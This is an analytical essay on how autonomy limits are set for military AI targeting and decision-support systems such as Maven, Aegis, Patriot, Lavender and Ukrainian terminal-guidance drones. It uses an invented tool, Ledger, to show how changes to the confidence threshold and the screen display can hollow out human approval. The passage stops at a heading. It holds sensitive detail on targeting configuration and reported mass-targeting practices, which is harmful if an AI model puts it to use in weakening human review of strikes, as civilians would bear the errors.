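# Who should set autonomy limits for AI decision-support and targeting systems, and on what basis

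## What an autonomy limit is, and which systems need one

An autonomy limit is a rule that states what a computer system may do without a person acting, within what bounds, and who may change the rule. A hospital sets one when it lets software suggest a drug dose but requires a doctor to sign the prescription. So does an army that lets software propose targets but requires an officer to give the order to fire. The military case is harder because the outcome is a strike, and few people outside the chain of command ever see how it was decided.

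Weapons that can attack on their own have existed for decades. By the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy radar emitters, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in the online law and security journal Just Security. The newer development is targeting software used in headquarters. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps showed that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, could do work that had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. During the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used AI to help strike 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. The figure of 2,000 comes from a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, whose authenticity Task & Purpose,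 a military news site, confirmed in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Many teams can work at once, so the rate does not show how long anyone looked at a given target, but it does explain why people outside the specialist literature now argue about what the software may do alone.

### The targeting cycle

Armed forces call the steps from finding a possible target to assessing the strike the targeting cycle. "Kill chain" is the informal name for the part that ends in the attack. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses several published doctrines into four phases. First, commanders set the goals. Second, staff identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Third, forces find the listed person or object again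 and strike it. Fourth, somebody assesses the result. In practice the phases overlap, and forces may return to earlier ones.

Software can be used in every phase, but its use in setting goals is still mostly a hope, apart from wargames that may influence a commander's thinking. In the second phase, it can already flag a person as a possible target because that person's movements and habits correlate with those of people under suspicion, and it can rank the resulting names. One US company has advertised a chatbot that helps choose the munition. Some commentators want to use similar tools to improve estimates of civilian harm. In the third phase, software tracks targets and recommends an available weapon. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. The third phase is also the only one in which a machine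 can itself release force. In the fourth phase, software helps assess the damage.

Decision-support systems gather information, rank options or recommend actions, but leave the act to a person. Blanchard and Bruun distinguish three functions: describing a situation, forecasting what will happen next, and prescribing an action, for instance by nominating a target. A single product may perform any or all of these. Even a simple ranking tool influences the outcome, because it determines which potential targets an officer looks at first and which ones nobody reviews.

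### Weapons, and software that is not a weapon

Most of the debate takes its terms from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage ...". A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". It may still acquire and track possible targets, alert the operator to them, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target.

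A "specific target group" means a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and not a type of tank. An operator who sets a weapon to attack that formation has therefore selected its targets, whereas setting it to attack any tank of a given model leaves the selection to the weapon.

The directive does not define a decision-support system. It excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", along with cyber capabilities, mines and unarmed platforms.

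Commentators more often describe autonomy by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. With a person in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that person has selected. A person on the loop watches and can stop an engagement that the weapon has begun. With a person out of the loop, nobody needs to act after activation. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pairs the three phrases with semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. However, the Pentagon itself classes an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it can select and engage targets without waiting for the supervisor.

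A Defense Department official told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive contains no such requirement. The Center for Strategic and International Studies had already made this point about the 2012 version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy and that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The department requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. Judgment here covers how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A commander who releases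 an autonomous weapon over a stretch of sea, after thinking carefully about which vessels sail there, can therefore meet the standard without choosing the individual targets.

A weapon's category also depends on how people choose to operate it, not on its hardware alone. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each engagement. The Altius is thus reportedly used as a semi-autonomous weapon, despite its capacity for autonomy, because somebody set an autonomy limit by choosing to restrict it.

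### The four parts of a limit

A usable limit has four parts, and a rule that leaves one out tends to fail at exactly that point.

It has to name the function: finding, identifying, ranking, recommending or engaging. "The system supports targeting" names none of them.

An autonomy limit has to specify the human role, including who starts each step. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new, unpublished targeting doctrine, which Amoussou (2026) describes in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, based on Bloomberg's reporting. Under existing procedure, a human operator initiates each action; the new doctrine foresees AI initiating some steps while a human supervises. A defence official told Bloomberg that current tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Even if that is true, the human role in those steps will have shifted from starting them to supervising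 them.

The third part is the operating envelope, which is the set of places, times, target types and conditions for which somebody has tested and cleared the system. The U.S. Department of Defense asks that weapons complete engagements within a time frame and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they should break off the engagement or request more input from the operator. Blanchard and Bruun list much the same controls on target type, duration and geographical range.

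The last element is the power to change the rule. The Pentagon requires new approval from senior officials when an approved autonomous weapon gets substantially different algorithms, missions, environments or targets. Without a provision like this, a software update could undo the limit.

Ledger is an invented example of a target-recommendation tool, sold by a company to a state's army. It runs in a brigade headquarters, where it marks military vehicles in drone video and radar data, ranks them by threat and recommends which artillery battery should fire. A data link already connects it to the batteries, so changing one setting would let it send the fire order itself. Its full autonomy limit is as follows:

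| Part of the limit | Ledger's terms |
|---|---|
| Function | Ledger may find, identify and rank artillery pieces, rocket launchers and armoured vehicles, and recommend a battery. It may not propose people or buildings, and it may not send a fire order. |
| Human role | A targeting officer examines the sensor images behind each proposal, accepts or rejects that one target, and sends the fire order. An acceptance expires after ten minutes, or once the vehicle has moved 200 metres. |
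| Operating envelope | Ledger makes proposals only in daylight, inside a mapped zone of 30 by 20 kilometres, at least 500 metres from any inhabited building, and from images less than five minutes old. Outside these bounds it shows images without proposals. |
| Who may change it | The brigade commander may tighten any term. Only the defence ministry may loosen one, after new tests. The company may not install a new version without the ministry's consent. |

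These terms could be written in several places. A software setting can block the fire order, much as the Patriot's manual mode leaves the engagement to its operator. The company could put the ban on proposing people into its contract or its usage policy, the rules a supplier makes for its customers. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over a similar question, the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and against whom they may use force, could include the 500-metre distance. A ministry directive could specify who may loosen each limit.

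Statutes and treaties rank above the ministry's own rules, but so far both have mostly produced procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days, to report annually until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to disclose waivers. States have discussed such weapons under a United Nations weapons convention since 2014 without agreeing on a definition.

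The places where an autonomy limit can be set differ most in how quickly the limit can be removed. An operator can change a setting in seconds and a commander can reissue rules of engagement overnight, but amending a treaty may take a decade. Limits that are slow to remove are also slow to update, which is a problem when the supplier ships a new version of the system every few months.

### When a target list is nearly always struck

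Ledger, as the table describes it, looks like decision support. If it proposes 200 targets in one week and the officers accept 196, has the army fielded a tool that recommends targets, or a weapon that selects them with the officers' formal approval?

The officers keep their formal authority, but Ledger's proposals determine almost everything. The distinction between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it therefore gives little help here, although most people would accept it. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that this distinction is the critical one.

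The acceptance rate alone is not enough to answer the question either. If Ledger misidentified four of the 200 vehicles and the officers rejected those four, the approval step caught every error. If it misidentified 20, the officers approved at least 16 wrong targets, whichever four they rejected. The answer depends on how many of the misidentified vehicles the officers rejected, and a headquarters may learn its tool's error rate only after the strikes, if at all.

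As worded, the directive probably doesn't cover Ledger, which carries no munition, because the U.S. Department of Defense excludes systems that are not weapon systems. This reading is somewhat strained, since the directive's glossary defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement", which is close to what Ledger does. But even on a strict reading, Ledger would at most be part of a semi-autonomous weapon, because such weapons may cue and rank targets as long as the operator keeps the decision.

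A system's label determines which of the directive's requirements apply to it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons must pass, but they must still have realistic testing, understandable controls and trained operators. The directive itself imposes none of these requirements on software that is not a weapon system.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose that any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon system, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one. They note that the Pentagon's definition depends on the human's role, not on what the system is made of, yet people read it as a definition of drones and munitions. The software that directs the drones can fuse sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when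 and what to strike, and Bondar and Mande expect it to do so soon without an operator in the loop. They point to Ukraine, where drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions and a battlefield-management system called Delta connects the around 400 types of drone in use. If such software makes the lethal decision, a definition limited to munitions leaves that decision outside the testing and accountability rules.

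The argument is good on consistency. A chain of software that picks a target and fires a missile does what the Harpy does, so it would be odd to regulate only the Harpy. The argument helps less with Ledger, which is the hard case. Ledger waits for an officer's acceptance, so the proposed definition excludes it, however reflexive that acceptance has become. The same paper also contains a much wider definition, which covers any agent within the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That would cover Ledger, but it would plausibly also cover the program that schedules fuel trucks for the artillery, and a rule that broad would be hard to apply rigorously.

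A more moderate article in Just Security argues that the directive needs an update with finer distinctions, not an overhaul. In its example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't say whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. The commander selected a specific group of targets, but the group has dispersed, and the swarm would have to decide which tanks had belonged to it. Ledger's ten-minute expiry is one answer, though a blunt one. The article adds that the present categories do not clearly cover "agentic warfare", Scale AI's term for AI that plans, tests and executes multi-step actions. It also accepts that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of connected platforms than in any single weapon. This concedes much of what Bondar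 and Mande want, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to rewrite the central definition or add to it.

Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by how they cause harm. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision, so a false identification leads directly to an attack unless something prevents it. A decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes its output and acts on it. The precautions for a weapon are therefore limits set before launch and a means of stopping it, while those for a support system depend on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard its output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that users may come to approve recommendations passively, which makes the indirect route to harm hard to distinguish from the direct one. Because the Patriot and similar systems can fall into either category depending on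 their mode, they advise policymakers to examine the conditions of use: what the system connects to, who must authorise what, and how tasks move between person and machine during the targeting cycle.

A practical way to decide which systems need an autonomy limit is to suppose that the output is wrong and that the person passes it on unchecked. If the result would be a strike on the wrong people, the system needs a limit, whether or not anyone calls it a weapon. Under this test, Ledger needs a limit but the fuel scheduler doesn't. This seems the most workable approach for a tool like Ledger, where the data link to the batteries and the officers' habits matter more than the label.

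On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. As the deadline arrived in early September, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's AI mandate* argued that hardcoding human control would do more good than defining killer robots. No reissued directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 wording is still the version to debate.

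### Five tests for whoever sets the limit

The company, the brigade, the ministry, a parliament or a conference of states could each claim the right to set limits like Ledger's ten minutes and 500 metres. Five questions help to compare them.

1. Knowledge of the system. Does the limit-setter understand what the tool does, where it fails and how people use it? The company knows Ledger's model, while the brigade knows the terrain and how tired its officers are. Buying the tool does not confer this knowledge: AI systems can fail in ways that users, as Blanchard and Bruun put it, find highly unpredictable or barely perceptible.

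2. Incentives. What does the limit-setter gain from a loose limit, and what from a tight one? Defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, Just Security warns. A commander under fire has reasons of a different kind to want faster approvals.

3. Legitimacy. By what right does this person or body decide for those who bear the consequences? They include the brigade's own soldiers, the citizens in whose name it fights, and the people who live near Ledger's zone, who may have no vote in the matter at all.

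4. Accountability. When a strike inside the limit kills the wrong people, who answers for it, and to whom? The official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility on the human operator and the chain of command, and not on the software. That covers the officer who accepted the target. It is less clear that it covers whoever decided that ten-minute-old approvals were fresh enough.

5. Power to enforce. Can the limit-setter detect a breach and stop it? A block in Ledger's software prevents the fire order from leaving headquarters, for as long as nobody with access removes it. A clause in the company's contract prevents nothing by itself, and a company with no view of how the brigade uses Ledger may never learn that anyone broke it.

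## How autonomy is set in targeting products now in use

Several decisions determine how much a fielded targeting product may do without human input. A defence ministry writes a requirement, engineers build one or more operating modes to meet it, and commanders or crews choose among those modes, sometimes years after the contract. The level of autonomy also depends on settings that people rarely describe as autonomy, such as the score a detection needs before it appears on a screen. The level in use can therefore be well below what the product is capable of.

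### Ship defences with selectable modes

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that US warships carry as a last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy, it is the only deployed weapon of its kind that can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, and assess whether it has destroyed them, by itself. It has two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer determines that an object is a threat and fires. In manual mode, the computer still identifies the threat but only recommends firing, and an operator fires the gun.

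The Phalanx has an automatic mode because incoming missiles leave little time for human approval. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile from the ship, as Lendon reported for CNN in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a mile in about six seconds. If a person had to approve each shot at that range, the gun could rarely fire in time. The newer Block 1B version can also engage small boats and helicopters, but its design keeps a person in the loop for these targets, which are slower and presumably easier to confuse with civilian traffic.

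Aegis, the combat system that links radar and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers, offers a wider choice. The requirement for it dates from the Cold War. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explained in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that Soviet warships and bombers could fire many anti-ship missiles at a carrier group almost at once, and that the Navy knew its older weapons could not cope. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise says that Aegis and the Army's Patriot have automatic modes because large raids would overwhelm human operators. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) adds that both systems can return quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

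On ships with the Aegis combat system, the crew sets much of the system's autonomy. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the US Naval War College, describes how operators obtain the characteristics of likely threats before a deployment and write if-then rules called "doctrine statements". The rules sort radar contacts by range, bearing, altitude, course, speed, identity and response to a friend-or-foe signal. One rule might, for instance, treat as hostile anything that flies low and fast towards the ship without a friendly signal. If a contact meets the conditions, Aegis can calculate a firing solution, select a weapon and launch it without human action. According to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, threats can be paired with weapons manually, semiautomatically or automatically, and crews enter doctrine by hand to "adjust and select"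 the automated reactions.

Montgomery reports that the Navy normally requires human action before Aegis engages a target, both in the doctrine statements and through a Fire Inhibit Switch, a keyed switch that disables the missile launcher. Operators said in interviews that they regard a decision to kill as the commanding officer's responsibility and do not trust the system enough to make it. They distrust it partly because they do not understand how the doctrine statements interact, and partly because the radar can register contacts that do not exist, or miss real ones, in turbulent air and near cluttered coastlines. The Navy classifies the radar's error rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether the operators trust the radar too little.

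Rich Calabrese, a director at the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, similarly said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that the crew decides how autonomously Aegis operates, based on its trust in the system. Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously", he said. The company has been adding probabilities and reasons to the display to raise that trust. It expects crews to rely more on command by negation, in which the system proceeds unless somebody stops it. Calabrese sells automation, so he has an interest in that forecast, but Montgomery, a naval officer, has a similar worry. Montgomery's paper opens with an imagined destroyer in the South China Sea that has less than five seconds to react to incoming missiles, and sinks because its captain had configured Aegis to wait for permission on a peacetime mission. NAVSEA, the Navy command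 that buys and maintains ships, still says operators select the weapon.

The Army made the opposite choice with Patriot, although the two systems detect and classify targets in nearly identical ways. It expected heavy missile attacks within a narrow area, and trained junior-ranking crews to supervise a system that fired by itself. Commanders in Iraq required a human decision for each engagement only after friendly-fire losses in 2003. Since the services set such similar systems so differently, the technology does not determine the mode. Montgomery attributes the difference to the threats each service expected and to the Navy's fear that one stray missile could start a crisis.

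US policy leaves this choice open because it does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz also points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Deveraux's US Army War College monograph, *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026), finds that Pentagon policy covers how to get an autonomous weapon approved for development but includes little on what a commander must do before using one. Deveraux also argues that people are always in control of such weapons because they design them, assign their missions and decide where and when to use them. Aegis partly supports this, because a doctrine statement written in port is a human judgment about a later engagement. But the argument depends on crews understanding the rules they write, and the operators Montgomery interviewed did not fully understand theirs.

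### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because it had too few analysts to search its drone video by eye. By 2019, US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than four million hours of video. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review of public reporting up to September 2024, traces Maven's expansion. By the end of its first year, Maven was supporting operations against the Islamic State. It later took in satellite images, infrared sensor data and location tags, and combined them on a single map, where yellow boxes mark potential targets and blue boxes mark places that forces may not strike.

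In February 2024, Maven helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command said that people checked its recommendations and that it did not make the decision to strike. By 2026, Maven also included Anthropic's large language model Claude. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026), a paper from the European think tank cep, reports that Maven still sends targets through the chain of command for approval.

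The best-known figure about Maven, that 20 people could do the work of 2,000, measures productivity. It also means that each unit of output now has about a hundredth of the human labour behind it. Some of the lost labour was presumably clerical work that can be lost without harm, such as copying coordinates between systems, but some may have been the second look at a doubtful image. The published figure doesn't separate the two.

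It also doesn't show where in the targeting cycle the labour was saved, which matters because very little targeting happens at the moment of approval. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) drew on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners and estimated that intelligence staff do about 85 to 90 percent of the targeting work. They analyse, vet and validate possible targets, and nominate and prioritise some of them. A tool that supports this work can therefore shape most of a targeting decision before a commander sees it. The official statement that Maven finds targets but doesn't decide on strikes may be accurate about the last step, but it doesn't settle how much Maven shapes the earlier ones.

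The Pentagon has not published the confidence score at which a yellow box appears, the share of proposals that officers reject, or the time they spend on each. The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which manages part of the programme, has said that its models match or outperform people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but this claim is hard to assess without knowing the test conditions. Without such figures, outsiders cannot even establish what part the software played in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab.

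### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army built its targeting software to produce more targets. In 2019, its chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, created a division to generate more targets faster. In 2022, he said the division identified as many targets in a month as the army once had in a year. According to official figures, the army attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the Gaza war, or about 430 a day.

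Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender marks people. Most of what is known about how soldiers used them comes from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose reporters interviewed intelligence personnel. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that they could not independently verify these accounts.

Lavender reportedly scores each of Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learns the characteristics of known members and looks for similar characteristics in surveillance data. Before Lavender, officers checked by hand that a person was a senior operative, confirmed the address and established when the person was at home. According to the investigation, officers made such checks on samples of Lavender's list for the first two weeks of the war. When a sample was 90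 percent accurate, the army stopped these checks and treated the list as if it were an order. Officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to make sure that the person was male.

The Guardian reported that 37,000 people were on the list. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all of them would take about 206 hours, roughly a week's work for five people. If the 90 percent accuracy found in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. It is unknown how the officers drew the sample or what they counted as a correct identification. Küsters and Conradie cite 90 percent as the share of identified targets that were legitimate, but one reported sample is not enough to support that.

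The army disputes this account. In June 2024, it said that Gospel and Lavender merely help analysts cross-reference intelligence, and that human analysts always identify the targets. It says that intelligence researchers examine Gospel's suggestions, and that operational and legal teams then do the same. A source told +972 that staff worked through Gospel's suggestions with a checklist, and that superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced.

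Both descriptions could fit the same software. Nadibaidze and colleagues report one analyst's view that Lavender was meant as a database for looking up persons of interest, and that the army may have used it in practice to validate targets. If so, Lavender became more autonomous without any change to its code, because officers stopped doing a step its designers had assumed they would do. But the accounts do conflict on whether an analyst independently identified each person before a strike, and only internal records could settle that. The April 2026 paper by Küsters and Conradie still relies on press investigations and academic commentary for Gaza and contains no newer figures on review times.

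### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack alone

The pilot of a small attack drone steers it by a live video link. Jamming tends to be worst near the target, and the signal also weakens as the drone drops behind trees and buildings, so the pilot often loses the picture just before impact. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers the drone into the target, even if the link fails.

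In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) distinguish "last mile targeting" from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. The distinction is easy to miss. For example, Heller (2023), in the Harvard National Security Journal, cited Ukraine's Punisher drone and Russia's Lancet as weapons that attack without human intervention, but described the Lancet's target as preselected, meaning someone had chosen it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a drone that homes in on a target its pilot has marked is semi-autonomous.

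Two settings keep it in that category. The first is how far from the target the pilot may hand over control. The second is what the drone does if it loses the marked object, for example when a truck drives under trees. If the drone breaks off or flies on to the last known position, the attack is still limited to the target the pilot chose. If it looks for another truck, the software is selecting targets. The only difference between these behaviors may be a line of code that pilots don't see.

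US officials faced a similar problem with LOCAAS, a small loitering missile that the US military developed after the 1991 Gulf War, and decided not to field it. The missile could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers and attack whatever matched its target library. It passed its tests, but defence leaders judged that the risk of hitting the wrong thing was too high, especially as the search grew longer or wider, according to CNAS's *Principles*. A data link would have let an operator intervene, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack. Ukraine cannot count on its data link either. Terminal guidance limits the danger because it leaves the software a few hundred metres of flight and one marked target, rather than a wide area to search.

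Jamming is a strong reason for this choice only when the drone depends on a radio link. Both sides now also fly drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. Cables snag and limit the drone's range, but where one is practical, there is little reason to let the drone guide itself.

No central authority set the level of autonomy for all of Ukraine's drones. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe technology companies from Ukraine and abroad supplying the armed forces with increasingly autonomous models. In March 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced an AI centre with British support and confirmed that battlefield data was being used to train the targeting models in the Delta battlefield-management system. Models that recognise vehicles more reliably would make it easier to move from following a marked target to finding one. The most useful figure would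 be how often the guidance switches from the marked object to something else, but Wood and colleagues warn that armed forces often classify such details or release them only in part.

### Settings that work as limits

Most of the choices described so far are between named modes, such as automatic, manual or auto-fire. Other choices are made in configuration menus and can matter as much.

A confidence threshold is the score above which software treats a detection as worth proposing. Lavender's scores run from 1 to 100, and somebody has to pick a cut-off to turn them into a list of targets. Lowering the cut-off adds names and normally raises the proportion of wrong ones. MetaConstellation, which the US software company Palantir makes and Ukrainian forces have used, has a related setting. According to Palantir, users can define triggers for automatic alerts, which also determines what they will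 not be alerted to.

A default determines what happens when nobody acts. Under Aegis's usual practice, the ship launches no missile unless someone acts, whereas under command by negation, silence counts as consent. Defaults can also surprise the people who rely on them. In one of the Patriot shootdowns, according to CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the operator brought the battery to "ready" while it was in auto-fire mode, which amounted to an order to fire.

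Batch approval lets an officer accept many proposals in one action. The reported decision to treat Lavender's whole list as an order would be an extreme case, because one judgment about a sample of the list replaced separate judgments about thousands of people. Displaying more proposals has a similar but milder effect, since an officer who must review twice as many in the same time has half as long for each.

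The evidence shown with a proposal determines what an officer can object to. Aegis's newer displays give a probability or a reason, and Maven's blue boxes show a protected site next to a possible target. An officer shown only a name and a score of 87 has much less basis for an objection.

Finally, some people want the law to set a minimum time for human review. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. The exemption makes sense, since five seconds was nearly all the time the Gravely had. For deliberate targeting, though, five seconds is a quarter of the review time that critics of Lavender consider far too short. A single minimum probably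 cannot suit both kinds of system.

Ledger, the invented targeting tool, illustrates how much such settings can matter. Suppose a targeting officer has four hours a day to review its proposals. At first, Ledger shows only vehicles that score at least 90 out of 100, with full-size images from three sensors beside each. Then a new staff officer, who wants to miss fewer enemy guns, lowers the threshold to 70. To fit the longer list on the screen, the staff officer shows only one cropped image of each vehicle and puts the others two clicks away.

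| | Original settings | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum score | 90 | 70 |
| Evidence on screen | Three full-size images | One cropped image |
| Proposals per day | 60 | 480 |
| Wrong proposals | 3 | 72 |
| Time for each | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |
| Wrong proposals rejected | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 1 | 60 |
| Share of all proposals accepted | 96.7% | 97.5% |

The figures are invented, on the assumption that the officer accepts every correct proposal. Wrong acceptances rise from one a day to 60, but the acceptance rate, which a ministry would most likely monitor, hardly changes. The officer used to catch two errors in three and now catches one in six, because the cropped picture shows little more than what misled the software.

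Ledger is still a decision-support system and complies with its written limit. It proposes only vehicles, the officer looks at an image and accepts one target at a time, and the zone and the ten-minute expiry are unchanged. Only the ministry may loosen a term of the limit, but the threshold and the screen layout are not among the terms. The company also may not install a new version without consent, and nobody has installed one. A better limit would set a minimum score, a maximum number of proposals per officer per hour, and the images that must be open before the accept button works, and would count any change to them as a loosening.

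### The grounds people give

The reasons for these settings vary widely in quality. Military need is the best documented, at least for ship defence, where anyone can compare how fast a missile arrives with how fast a person can react. Jamming is nearly as good a reason, because an army can measure where links fail and limit autonomy to those places.

A staff shortage is a weaker reason for autonomy. Having four million hours of video to review is a good reason to let software search it, but it isn't evidence that the software identifies vehicles correctly. Israel's reason was a different need, to produce targets faster, which conflicts directly with careful review. In October 2023, an Israeli colonel told The Jerusalem Post that the army could for the first time assemble targets faster than it attacked them. Once that is true, a shortage of targets no longer explains a 20-second check.

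Advertising is better evidence of what a product can do than of how armed forces set it. General Dynamics' *Naval Platform Systems*, a product page, advertises Phalanx's "completely autonomous" operation, and Anduril says its Lattice software coordinates tasks at speeds "beyond human capacity". Such claims may well influence what a ministry buys, but the US Navy bought a highly automated Aegis and then fitted a key to restrict it.

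In the published accounts, law is mainly a reason to keep a person somewhere in the process. The Israeli army refers to its legal teams. Concern about unintended attacks, which the law of war requires commanders to avoid, helped stop LOCAAS. None of the accounts traces a particular setting, such as a score of 90 or a 20-second review, to a legal rule.

Public image is the hardest basis for autonomy limits to document, since few officials would admit to it. It did change who built Maven, because Google let its contract lapse after employees protested in 2018 and other companies continued the work. The protest does not seem to have changed what the software was allowed to do.

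## Whether human approval works as a limit

Officials who publicly describe a limit on autonomy usually promise that a person decides, whatever the basis for the limit. They word this promise in three ways, and a system can satisfy one wording while violating another.

"Human in the loop" is the least demanding requirement. A strike violates it only if nobody authorised the strike, and Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, counts even an operator who picks from a list of targets as in the loop. An officer who clicks "accept" after one second complies, because the rule requires approval but sets no standard for how the officer gives it.

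Campaigners meant "meaningful human control" to close that gap. Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, brought the phrase into the debate in 2013 and argued that international law should require such control over individual attacks. Its supporters have never agreed on what makes control meaningful. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that this ambiguity helped the phrase spread among diplomats. They propose three roles that a person must keep. The "fail-safe actor" can stop a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, the "accountability attractor" can fairly be held responsible for a violation, and the "moral agency enactor" makes life-and-death decisions. On this reading, control fails if any of these roles is unfilled, for instance because the reviewer sees only a cropped image and could not have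 noticed the error.

The Pentagon requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule covers design, an officer who has the chance to exercise judgment but doesn't use it does not break the rule. A weapon that gave commanders no real chance to judge would break it, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, so its own reviewers would have to find the breach.

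Ledger shows how much the formulas differ. With the lowered threshold, its officer had 30 seconds to review each proposal and accepted 60 wrong ones a day.

| Formula | What would break it | Does Ledger's hurried officer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A strike that no person authorised | No |
| Meaningful human control | No agreed test; for Amoroso and Tamburrini, an empty role | Probably, because the officer can no longer act as a fail-safe |
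| Appropriate levels of human judgment | A weapon whose design leaves too little room for judgment | No, and the directive probably doesn't cover Ledger anyway |

Diplomats have since moved away from "meaningful human control". The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command. A commander would state the purpose, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and leave the execution to the machine, as armies already do with trusted subordinates. But subordinates get this freedom because they share the commander's understanding of the mission, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of the principles involved. For a tool like Ledger, the change would also remove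 the only check on individual targets, which would be a serious loss if the check works.

### The argument for approval

In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. The opposite view needs five premises about any wrong proposal:

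1. The reviewer has information that would reveal the error.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer is competent to see what it means.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.
5. The reviewer does refuse.

A wrong proposal can become a strike only if at least one of the five premises fails. If each premise holds nine times out of ten, given that the ones before it hold, approval stops 59 percent of wrong proposals (0.9 to the fifth power) and lets 41 percent through. The failures would also cluster, because a rush takes away time, fresh information and the freedom to object at once.

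### Information: the Minab school

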